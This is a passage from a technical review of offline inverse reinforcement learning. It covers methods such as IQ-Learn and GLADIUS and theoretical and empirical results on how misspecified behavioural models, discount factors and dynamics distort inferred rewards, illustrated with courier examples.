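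Zeng and colleagues' method had the highest average score in six of the nine combinations, but in none of the three with the hopper, where it came last on medium data. It improved when the transition data covered more of what the expert did, as the theory predicts. These scores measure how well the learned policy performs. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned from one dataset to label the transitions in another, and a policy trained on those labels did about as well. But the robot and its physics were the same in both datasets, so this doesn't test whether the reward still works when the environment changes.

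A later method, *BiCQL-ML* (2025), keeps the likelihood formulation and adds conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions with little support in the data.

### Learning the Q-function directly

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the repeated search for a policy. The soft Bellman equations turn a soft Q-function into a policy π_Q and, when rearranged, into a reward:

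r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V_soft(s′)]

Any Q at all is the correct soft Q-function for its own r_Q, so the algorithm can adjust Q alone and read off the reward at the end. In one offline version, with β = 1, it maximises the average over the records of

log π_Q(a|s) − r_Q(s, a)² / 4α,

where α sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards.

The first term of IQ-Learn's objective is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that this term doesn't change if we add any function of the state to Q, which is potential shaping. The choice among the shaped rewards therefore depends only on the penalty, which favours small rewards for convenience. IQ-Learn also keeps the rest of the maximum-entropy assumption, including that demonstrators make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

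With a single demonstration and no access to the environment, IQ-Learn matched the expert on one simple control task and came close on another. On the hopper robot, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but this is one task in one environment, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily. Zeng and colleagues left IQ-Learn out of their comparison because its performance was unstable. Gains over cloning also don't necessarily come from the inverse method. Kang cites a 2022 analysis in which Li and co-authors attribute ValueDICE's advantage over a strong cloning baseline entirely to network design and regularisation.

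A stronger assumption can remove the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each state has an *anchor action* with a reward the analyst already knows. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, fits Q to the recorded choices and makes it satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action. GLADIUS also fits a second function to predict the value of the next state, so it needs no model of the transition probabilities. It recovers rewards only for states and actions that the data covers.

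The inferred rewards depend heavily on the anchor. In the courier example, the courier chooses the station 80% of the time from either place, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If the analyst sets the reward for staying to 0 in both places, the reward must be 13.9 for driving to the station and −13.9 for driving to the harbour. If the analyst instead sets the reward for driving to 0 in both directions, the reward must be 0.73 for staying at the station and −0.73 for staying at the harbour. Both sets of rewards fit the log equally well.

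### When the demonstrator's environment was different

So far the log and the learner have shared one environment. A self-driving car may instead learn from the driver of a different car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a maximum causal entropy learner that matches how much time the demonstrator spent in each state, without knowing that the demonstrator's transition probabilities T_E differ from its own, T_L. Compared with learning from demonstrations in its own environment, the loss is at most

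γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max over s, a of ‖T_L(·|s, a) − T_E(·|s, a)‖₁,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, and rewards depend only on the state.

Their example of how the loss arises can be adapted to the courier. Suppose that a bridge on the way to the station is raised on 10% of days, and the courier then gets stuck at the depot for good. Each later hour is worth 1 at the station and −1 at the depot. The learner works in a city where the bridge is always lowered, so to match the courier's time in each place, it deliberately drives to the depot on 10% of days. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it would earn by always driving to the station. The general bound allows a loss of 18 here, ten times the actual loss of 1.8, though the loss in the example does grow in proportion to the mismatch. The bound applies only to the learner's performance. The error in an inferred reward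 can be far worse, since in the worst case any error in the dynamics can mislead the inference.

Viano and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner alongside an imaginary opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and opponent together spend as much time in each state as the demonstrator did, then discards the opponent. With α = 0.9, the opponent makes every trip to the depot, the learner always heads for the station, and the loss disappears.

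In grid-world experiments, the robust version did better than the standard one as the demonstrator's environment became noisier, but sometimes did slightly worse when there was little noise. If the opponent is too weak, much of the loss remains, and if it is too strong, the learner becomes overcautious. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's strength, 1 − α, to half the distance between the learner's dynamics and a rough estimate of the demonstrator's. However, their main plots use whichever α performed best under the true reward, and someone with only a fixed log can't measure that performance.

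The algorithm also uses only the time the demonstrator spent in each place. If the bridge had never been up and the courier had deliberately driven over it to the depot on 10% of days, those times would have been the same, and with α = 0.9 the learner would again always head for the station.

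## Which wrong assumptions can ruin the inferred reward in the worst case?

In the raised-bridge example, the learner goes wrong because it has the wrong transition probabilities. It could also have the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of the courier's mistakes. Some of these errors hardly affect the inferred reward, while others can make it useless even with unlimited data. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate.

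### When the model and the demonstrator differ

Skalse and Abate describe the problem with two functions that turn rewards into policies. The demonstrator has a true reward R\* and behaves according to g, so the records show the policy g(R\*). The learner assumes a function f and looks for a reward R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R\*).

If f and g differ, the model f is misspecified. It is *robust* to g if every R_h that solves this equation is close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is. The definition also requires that f can account for every policy g produces, and that f gives a close enough answer when it is the correct model.

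The 2023 paper uses two standards for whether R_h is "close enough" to R\*. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, which is sufficient for someone who only wants the best policy in the original environment. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when choosing between two imperfect policies. Two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

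Under either standard, if f gives a close enough answer when it is correct, it is robust to a different model g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator may depart from the model only by acting as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational courier with twice the assumed β acts exactly like a courier with the assumed β and a doubled reward. Doubling a reward doesn't change its ranking of policies, so this error is harmless.

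A wrong model also can't extract information that isn't in the behaviour. If two couriers with different rankings act identically, no choice of f can guarantee the right ranking for both.

### What each model tolerates

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. The learner treats the recorded actions as the complete set of optimal actions. If the demonstrator takes any other set of actions under some reward, the learner returns a reward with different optimal policies. For instance, a single mistaken trip makes two roads look equally good. Even an optimal demonstrator generally doesn't reveal the full ranking, as with the courier who always heads for the station.

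The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving if we only need the optimal policies. It recovers them exactly when the best action in each state is also the most frequent one, with ties among the best actions appearing as ties in the frequencies. The learner infers the difference in value between two actions from

Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b) = (1/β) · log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ),

so the action it considers best is always the one the demonstrator takes most often. The other details of the frequencies don't affect the optimal policy. A courier who slips at random on 27% of trips therefore causes no trouble, although the exponential rule is wrong. A courier with a bad habit that appears on 70% of trips does.

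The theorem requires the demonstrator to take every action with positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition, because such algorithms would treat an action that never appears as very rare. The condition on ties is also stricter than many users need. If two roads are equally good and the courier takes one 60% of the time, the learner wrongly concludes that this road is better, but taking it is still optimal.

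The maximum causal entropy model can violate the most-frequent-action condition. Suppose the motorway is worth 0.3 and both branches of the park road are worth 0. With β = 1 and no discounting, a causal entropy demonstrator again adds 0.69 to the value of the park road for the choice of branches, so it takes the motorway only 40% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the park road is better by 0.39. Both models are standard descriptions of a noisy but competent demonstrator, but confusing them can lead to the wrong optimal policy.

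For the full ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. The true β may depend on the reward as a whole, so a courier may be more careful when working for a better-paying employer, but it must be the same in every state. Random slips break this rule. Suppose each trip passes two junctions. A wrong turn costs 1 at the first and 10 at the second, and the courier turns correctly 73% of the time at both. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers a cost of about 1 at each. Now compare two replacement drivers:

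| Driver | True loss per trip | Inferred loss per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong at the first junction | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong half the time at the second junction | 5 | 0.5 |

The learned reward gives the right optimal policy, which is to turn correctly at both junctions, but it prefers the worse driver.

The causal entropy model similarly tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus, 1/β. The conditions for the three models are as follows, assuming that the learner knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities:

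| Learner's model | Guarantees the right optimal policies if | Guarantees the right ranking if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimality | The demonstrator takes all optimal actions and no others | No general guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | The best actions are the most frequent in every state | The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with any β that is constant across states |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | The demonstrator follows this model, with any constant entropy weight |

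In their long 2024 article, Skalse and Abate explain why other models are probably robust to errors in their own noise parameter too. Suppose a model's policy changes continuously with the reward but doesn't depend on the reward's scale. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the policy unchanged, but by continuity the policy would also approach the one for a zero reward. Every reward would therefore lead to the same policy. A useful continuous model must depend on the reward's scale, so a wrong scale can usually compensate for an error in the noise parameter.

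### Measuring the distance between rewards

Both standards are all-or-nothing, so they don't distinguish tiny errors from huge ones. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model to still give similar optimal policies and a similar ranking. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no such guarantee.

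They first needed a suitable measure of error. The ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards, which Hong and co-authors use for a bound that grows linearly with the model's error, can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any decision. Meanwhile, a reward of 0.001 for the fast road and one of −0.001 are very close together but imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead use a *STARC distance*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, which they calculate in three steps:

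1. Consider all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by shifts between outcomes that preserve the average. Take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

Suppose a courier chooses among three routes every morning. Their true values are 3, 2 and 1, but the learned reward gives them 3, 1 and 2. The first step here amounts to subtracting the average, which leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). After each is divided by its length, √2, they differ by (0, 1, −1)/√2. This difference has length 1, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5.

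A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Under Skalse and Abate's formula, perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although they describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, because it is also the distance between any reward that distinguishes between policies and one that gives them all the same value.

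The distance has a direct connection to losses. Let J(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward, and suppose the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then the true loss from switching to π₂ satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible values.

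But the worst pair of policies might not include the policy we would use. In the example with three routes, the best route still has the highest learned reward. The error matters only if that route closes, because a courier following the learned reward would then take the route worth 1 instead of the one worth 2.

By this measure, both noise models tolerate a demonstrator who follows the model but acts on a slightly different reward. Under the exact condition in Skalse and Abate's long article, a permitted distance of 0.1 allows a difference of about 20% of the length of the reward from the first step.

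### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that predicts the demonstrator's policy almost perfectly is guaranteed to give an almost perfect reward only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, has this property. With these models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking.

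The simplest example is a demonstrator who is nearly indifferent between the options. With β = 1, a courier who values the fast road 0.02 more than the scenic road takes it on 50.5% of trips, and a courier with an equally strong preference for the scenic road takes the fast road on 49.5%. A change of one percentage point is enough to confuse the two, though their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Sampling error can also confuse them, since in a log of 100 trips there is about a 42% chance that the courier who prefers the fast road takes the scenic road more often.

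The courier in this example can lose at most 0.02 per trip, which hardly matters in practice. The STARC distance counts that loss as a total failure because it measures the loss relative to the largest possible loss, which is also 0.02.

Skalse and Abate agree that rewards so close to zero aren't very worrying in themselves. But considering only rewards of a certain length doesn't remove the problem, because we can add a large amount of potential shaping to both couriers' rewards, giving them the required length while the couriers remain almost indifferent.

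A better restriction would set a minimum length *after* the first step of the STARC calculation, which removes the shaping. If the gap between the two roads must be at least 1, the courier takes the better road at least 73% of the time, and the policy would have to change by at least 23 percentage points before the courier took both roads equally often. The restriction also needs a maximum length, because very different rewards can otherwise produce almost identical policies. If the three routes are worth 30, 20 and 10, a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 takes the best one more than 99.99% of the time. The same is true if they are worth 30, 10 and 20, although the two rewards are 0.5 apart.

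### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90

Errors in the discount factor γ are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely, and in reinforcement learning the choice of γ is often somewhat arbitrary. They prove that if a model's predictions don't change under potential shaping, any error in γ, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This result covers all three standard models.

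Their explanation uses a small environment in which the agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose a courier can drive directly to a customer for a reward of 1, or go via the station for a reward of 0.5 on the first leg and 1 on the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, the detour is worth 0.5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.40, so the courier should take it.

A learner that assumes γ = 0.90 can't distinguish this reward from one with potential shaping. Let Φ be the potential of the station, and let the other places have a potential of zero. Shaping adds 0.90 × Φ to the first leg and subtracts Φ from the second:

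| Φ | First leg | Second leg | Value of detour at γ = 0.90 | Value of detour at γ = 0.91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 9.5 | −9 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 900.5 | −999 | 1.40 | −8.59 |

At γ = 0.90 the two changes cancel, whatever Φ is. At γ = 0.91 the second leg counts for slightly more, so each visit to the station adds

0.90 × Φ − 0.91 × Φ = (0.90 − 0.91) × Φ.

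With Φ = 1,000 this is −10, while all the true rewards are about 1. The learned reward now favours the direct route by a wide margin. With Φ = −1,000 it would favour the detour by far too much.

The same thing happens if the courier's discount factor is really 0.91 and the analyst assumes γ = 0.90. With Boltzmann choice and a known β, the analyst can infer from the log that the detour is better by 0.41. At γ = 0.90, a reward of 0.51 for the first leg could explain this almost perfectly. But adding the shaping for Φ = 1,000 explains the log equally well, and the resulting reward is badly wrong at the courier's own discount factor.

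The figure of 0.5 follows from the triangle inequality. Two rewards that differ only by shaping at the demonstrator's discount factor produce the same behaviour, so the learner infers the same reward in both cases. At any other discount factor, the two rewards can rank all policies in opposite orders, which puts them at a distance of 1. The inferred reward must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them.

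A learned reward can also fail at a new discount factor even if the behavioural model was correct. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any policy, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance at the new discount factor is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

The same limit of 0.5 applies to any error in the transition probabilities, even for a single action in a single state. The cause is usually a reward that depends on an action's outcome, as with the earlier ferry that became slightly more punctual. Skalse and Abate give another example, in which an agent moves around a grid with slippery squares. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

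For example, one reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and also under the second ((−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1), so the two lead to identical behaviour. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

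If the agent slipped on only 1% of moves, the second reward would have to be 199 for each diagonal move to the right to keep the same average, so a smaller error again does harm only with a more extreme reward.

### How much the worst case matters

These theorems assume that the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy, as it would with unlimited data, so collecting more records doesn't remove the problem. A real log also adds sampling error.

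Skalse and Abate treat rewards more pessimistically. A single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if those rewards are strange and an algorithm is unlikely to choose them. They acknowledge that a model that fails their test could still give good answers for most rewards.

In the station example, Φ must exceed 41 before the direct route looks better at γ = 0.91. This threshold is the detour's true advantage of 0.41 divided by the error of 0.01 in the discount factor. Many algorithms would never return such a reward. If the learner limited all rewards to between −10 and 10, as in the linear programme based on Ng and Russell's inequalities, Φ couldn't exceed about 10.6. The resulting error would be at most 0.11, which is too small to change the decision here but could change it if the courier's true preference for the detour were only 0.05.

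More informative restrictions on the reward can block the constructions completely, though only if the true reward satisfies them:

- **The reward depends only on the state and action.** This rules out the grid example, because the learner can no longer move reward between outcomes. It doesn't rule out potential shaping, which can still cause errors when the transition probabilities or the discount factor are wrong.
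- **The reward depends only on the state.** This often removes the freedom to add shaping, as it did for the courier who heads for the station 80% of the time. The inferred advantage of an hour at the station was 1.54 with γ = 0.90, and it would be 1.52 with γ = 0.91, so a small error in γ now has a small effect.
- **Only one transition has a reward.** Skalse and Abate point out that no two such rewards differ by shaping, so their counterexample for the discount factor disappears. They explain that the discount factor then has no influence on which policies are optimal.

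This last explanation is right when each action has a guaranteed outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a courier cares only about making a delivery, and can take a ferry that arrives after one hour half the time and otherwise never arrives, or a road that always takes three hours. If the courier discounts the delivery by γ per hour, the ferry is worth 0.5γ and the road γ³. The ferry is better when γ is below about 0.71, so the best choice still depends on the discount factor.

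Restrictions like these don't make the models robust to new kinds of demonstrator. For every reward that remains possible, the demonstrator must still behave in a way that the model was robust to before the restriction.

Skalse and Abate also suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with 95% probability, and the learner returns a reward from that set whenever one fits the recorded behaviour. If the model is robust within the set, the learned reward is close enough to the true one with at least 95% probability. The set might contain only simple rewards, or rewards that are zero in most states. But a complicated reward may fit the recorded behaviour equally well, so the analyst needs other evidence that the true reward is simple.

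The results about γ apply to exponential discounting, which weights rewards by γᵗ. A large body of research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, as in the earlier example of the doughnut shop and the vegetarian café, describes people better. Skalse and Abate's long article leaves extending the theorems to hyperbolic discounting for future work. The argument doesn't carry over directly, because potential shaping cancels over time only when the weights are exponential.

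The most-frequent-action condition, however, doesn't depend on how demonstrators make decisions, so it also applies to hyperbolic demonstrators. When people usually put off a tedious task until the last day, their most frequent action on each earlier day is to wait. If starting at once would have been better, a Boltzmann learner will infer the wrong optimal policy, no matter how many of these people it observes.

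## How large are the errors with realistic biases and human data?

The worst-case examples in which the standard models fail often use strange rewards, so we can learn little from them about how much error an ordinary bias causes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, using theory, simulations and data from ten people.

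They describe the reward with parameters θ. In all their tests θ is a single number, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner's model π̃ predicts a policy for every θ, while the demonstrator really follows another policy, π\*. The learner chooses the estimate θ̃ under which its model makes the recorded actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error in a state with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

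KL(π\*‖π̃) = Σ π\*(a|s) · log( π\*(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ),

where the sum runs over actions. It is zero when the two policies agree. For example, a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 who values the fast road 1 more than the scenic road takes it on 73% of trips. If some bias lowers this to 70%, the divergence is only 0.0024, and the learner infers a preference of 0.85 instead of 1.

### A tiny bias in exactly the wrong place

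Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose true θ is far from the estimate. The error can be at least half the width of the permitted range. (Their theorem states a somewhat stronger bound, which can't hold if the estimate lies in the middle of the range.)

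In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is about 1 − a when θ is near 0, so low numbers are better, while high numbers are better when θ is near 1. The dataset contains a single choice, a = 1, so a Boltzmann learner infers that θ is near 1. But suppose θ is near 0 and the person has a bias that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 1 than the model predicts. If the affected interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it only about six times in 10,000, and the divergence from the model is about 0.01.

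This case requires the bias to affect exactly the recorded actions, but a typical dataset from this person would contain mostly other actions. Hong and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result needs an extra condition, *strong log-concavity* in the reward parameters. For every state and action, the curve of log π(a|s) against θ must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some c > 0. Then

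E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π\*‖π̃) ],

where θ\* is the true parameter. The left-hand average is over datasets, and the right-hand one is over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the estimate θ̃ fits the records at least as well as θ\* does, but no policy can fit them better than π\*. Moving from θ\* to θ̃ can therefore improve the average log probability by at most the KL divergence. Because the average log probability curves downward at a rate of at least c, it is at least (c/2)d² lower at a distance d from its peak. So (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence, which gives the bound.

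How useful this is depends on c. For the courier, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) across the preferences that the learner considers possible, where p is the probability of taking the fast road:

| Strongest preference considered | 2/c |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 301 |
| 10 | 44,000 |

In the first row, the error bound is 0.16 for the courier who takes the fast road on 70% of trips, close to the actual error of 0.15. In the last row, the bound is about 10, so it rules out almost nothing.

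Even an ordinary bias can cause large errors when preferences are strong. The driver from an earlier example, who is distracted 1% of the time, has a β × gap of 10, but the exponential rule gives 5.3. The divergence is only about 0.02, so a model can predict behaviour very well and still badly misestimate the strength of a preference.

Hong and colleagues also work out what the bound implies for two specific biases. If the demonstrator has false beliefs about the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most

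2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest absolute reward and Δ the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any action. If the demonstrator is short-sighted, with a discount factor γ\* instead of the assumed γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the second limit is 4.4. That is more than the divergence between a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 99.99%.

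Log-concavity can also fail in simple problems. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, so a record of upward moves fits two separate ranges of θ.

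### Tests with simulated and real people

The first tests use three small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps the agent and gives no reward. On 30% of moves, the agent goes in an unintended direction. The learner must infer the goal's value, assuming that the demonstrator is noisily optimal.

One simulated demonstrator underestimates the chance of unintended moves and heads for the goal even when the waypoint is much safer. Another is short-sighted and prefers the waypoint. For both, a small divergence between model and behaviour produced a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Hong and colleagues computed the demonstrator's behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so these errors come from the bias alone.

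The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number here is the pad's horizontal position. One demonstrator underestimated the engine power needed to move sideways, and another had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained one "human" policy on the pooled flights by behavioural cloning. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the human policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of the human policy rose, and small errors in the model never led to a very bad estimate.

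This is encouraging, but the test is easy. A pad's position is a single number that a player's steering indicates fairly directly. The mixtures also approach the human policy in a straight line, whereas a researcher improving a model of people may fix one bias and leave another in place. The demonstrator is a composite of ten players, so the test doesn't show how much the error varies from person to person.

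The game does have one important advantage: the researchers knew where the pad was. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why such knowledge is rare. To check an inferred reward against what a real person wants, researchers would usually have to infer those wants from the person's behaviour or reports. If they misunderstand the person's biases, the answer they check against is wrong too.

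### How far the results conflict

Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single reward fits the data best, although many rewards usually fit equally well. They also object that it measures error by the squared distance between parameters, which can be misleading, and that it relies on strong log-concavity without showing that the condition normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations and concede that someone who trusts the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

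The theorems are consistent with each other. Skalse and Abate show that a small error in behaviour is harmless only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different policies. Strong log-concavity guarantees a version of this. If two values of θ gave the same policy, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at the midpoint between them, so the probabilities there would add up to more than 1.

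The condition therefore excludes the potential shaping behind the discount-factor counterexample. If the station's potential Φ were one of the parameters, the curve would be flat in that direction and c would be zero. The tests also exclude it, because a learner that can vary only the value of a goal or the position of a pad cannot add shaping to the reward.

The choice of distance accounts for most of the remaining difference. If a courier is almost indifferent between two roads, getting the preferred road wrong is a tiny error by squared distance but the largest possible error by STARC distance. Hong and colleagues avoid measuring the loss directly because they don't know where the reward will be used, and in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss.

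The optimistic result applies when the analyst already knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate only a few parameters. Skalse and Abate's concerns remain for flexible rewards, such as neural networks.

### Biases that reveal more than rational choice

Chan and colleagues compared a wider range of biases. They start from the equation for optimal values,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

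and produce each bias by altering one part of it:

| Part of the equation | Alteration | Resulting bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Raise them to a power n and rescale | Too much or too little belief in one's control |
| Transition probabilities | Shift them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
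| Reward | Compress large values and reweight losses | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Reward plus future value | Move towards the larger of the two | Attention to the peak of an experience |
| Discounting | Lower γ, plan fewer steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated these demonstrators in 20 random decision processes, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner was given the type and strength of the bias and computed exact Bayesian probabilities for the rewards from records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Its score was the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that gives all 64 rewards equal probability, regardless of the data, scores ln 64, about 4.16.

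With 30 steps, every type of bias except the altered reward had at least one setting that was more informative than fully rational behaviour. Fairly strong optimism was the most informative. However, Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference harder, so a typical biased person isn't necessarily more informative than a rational one.

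A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational person because their behaviour may depend more on it. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a rational agent always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth anything, so its path shows whether it is.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The driver's reward had four possible weights on keeping to a target speed, so a learner that ignores the data has a log loss of ln 4, about 1.386. The table shows the results for three planning horizons, together with those of a second method that returns one best estimate of the reward weights:

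| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights (maximum 1) | Return from optimising the estimate (best = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

At horizon 7, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the behaviour gave almost no information about that weight. At the shorter horizons, a driver with a high enough weight on speed tried to overtake by going off the road. The log losses are about what we would expect if two of the four weights led to overtaking at horizon 3 (ln 2 ≈ 0.693) and only one did at horizon 5 (¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.824).

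Even at horizon 7, optimising the estimated reward gave 86% of the best return, although the estimated weights were poor.

### When inference is worse than the prior

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its results were far worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the data. Using the wrong model changed the results much more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another.

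Suppose the office worker considers only the next step, so she always buys the doughnut, worth 6, instead of starting the walk to the café. The café meal is worth 10 to her, but the learner's prior gives equal probability to 10 and 5. A learner that models her short-sightedness stays at 50%, because she would buy the doughnut in either case. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 assigns a 45% probability to her buying it if the meal is worth 10 and 98% if it is worth 5. After she buys ten doughnuts, its probability for the true value has fallen to 0.04%, and its log loss has risen from 0.7 to 7.8.

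This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that the error grows with the divergence, because here the divergence is large. The scores also differ. A point estimate of the reward stabilizes as data accumulates, while log loss can keep rising as the learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The learner's model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that assumed heavy discounting when the demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. For the office worker, any model in which the walk to the café has little appeal would prevent most of the error. Skalse and Abate cite this study as evidence that misspecification can cause large errors and that reducing it helps. But Chan and colleagues add that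 a learner needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They also simulated every demonstrator, so the analyst could always choose the correct type of bias.

### How reliable to assume the demonstrator is

Even when the Boltzmann model is right, the analyst has to choose β. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this choice affects a Bayesian method that estimates optimal Q-values and derives the reward from them. They simulated grid-world demonstrators with four values of β, from almost random to almost optimal. They then ran the method on each demonstrator assuming each of the four values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds.

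With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator (a lower β) than the true one. With more data, this advantage faded and assuming the true β worked better. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β, if it is constant across states, doesn't affect the inferred ranking of policies, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that is free to rescale the reward to compensate. A Bayesian learner has a prior that makes some sizes of reward more plausible than others. With little data, β then determines how much weight each recorded action gets relative to that prior.

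Suppose a learner knows that one road is better by exactly 1 but not which, and considers both possibilities equally likely. The courier has a true β of 1 and prefers the fast road. The learner's average log loss after three trips is as follows:

| Assumed β | Average log loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 (true value) | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.09 |
| No data used | 0.69 |

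About 16% of three-trip logs contain one fast trip and two scenic ones. Given such a log, a learner that assumes β = 5 assigns a 99.3% probability to the scenic road being better, because β = 5 implies that mistakes are very rare. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 assigns only 62%. After 100 trips, the average loss is below 0.001 for every β in the table.

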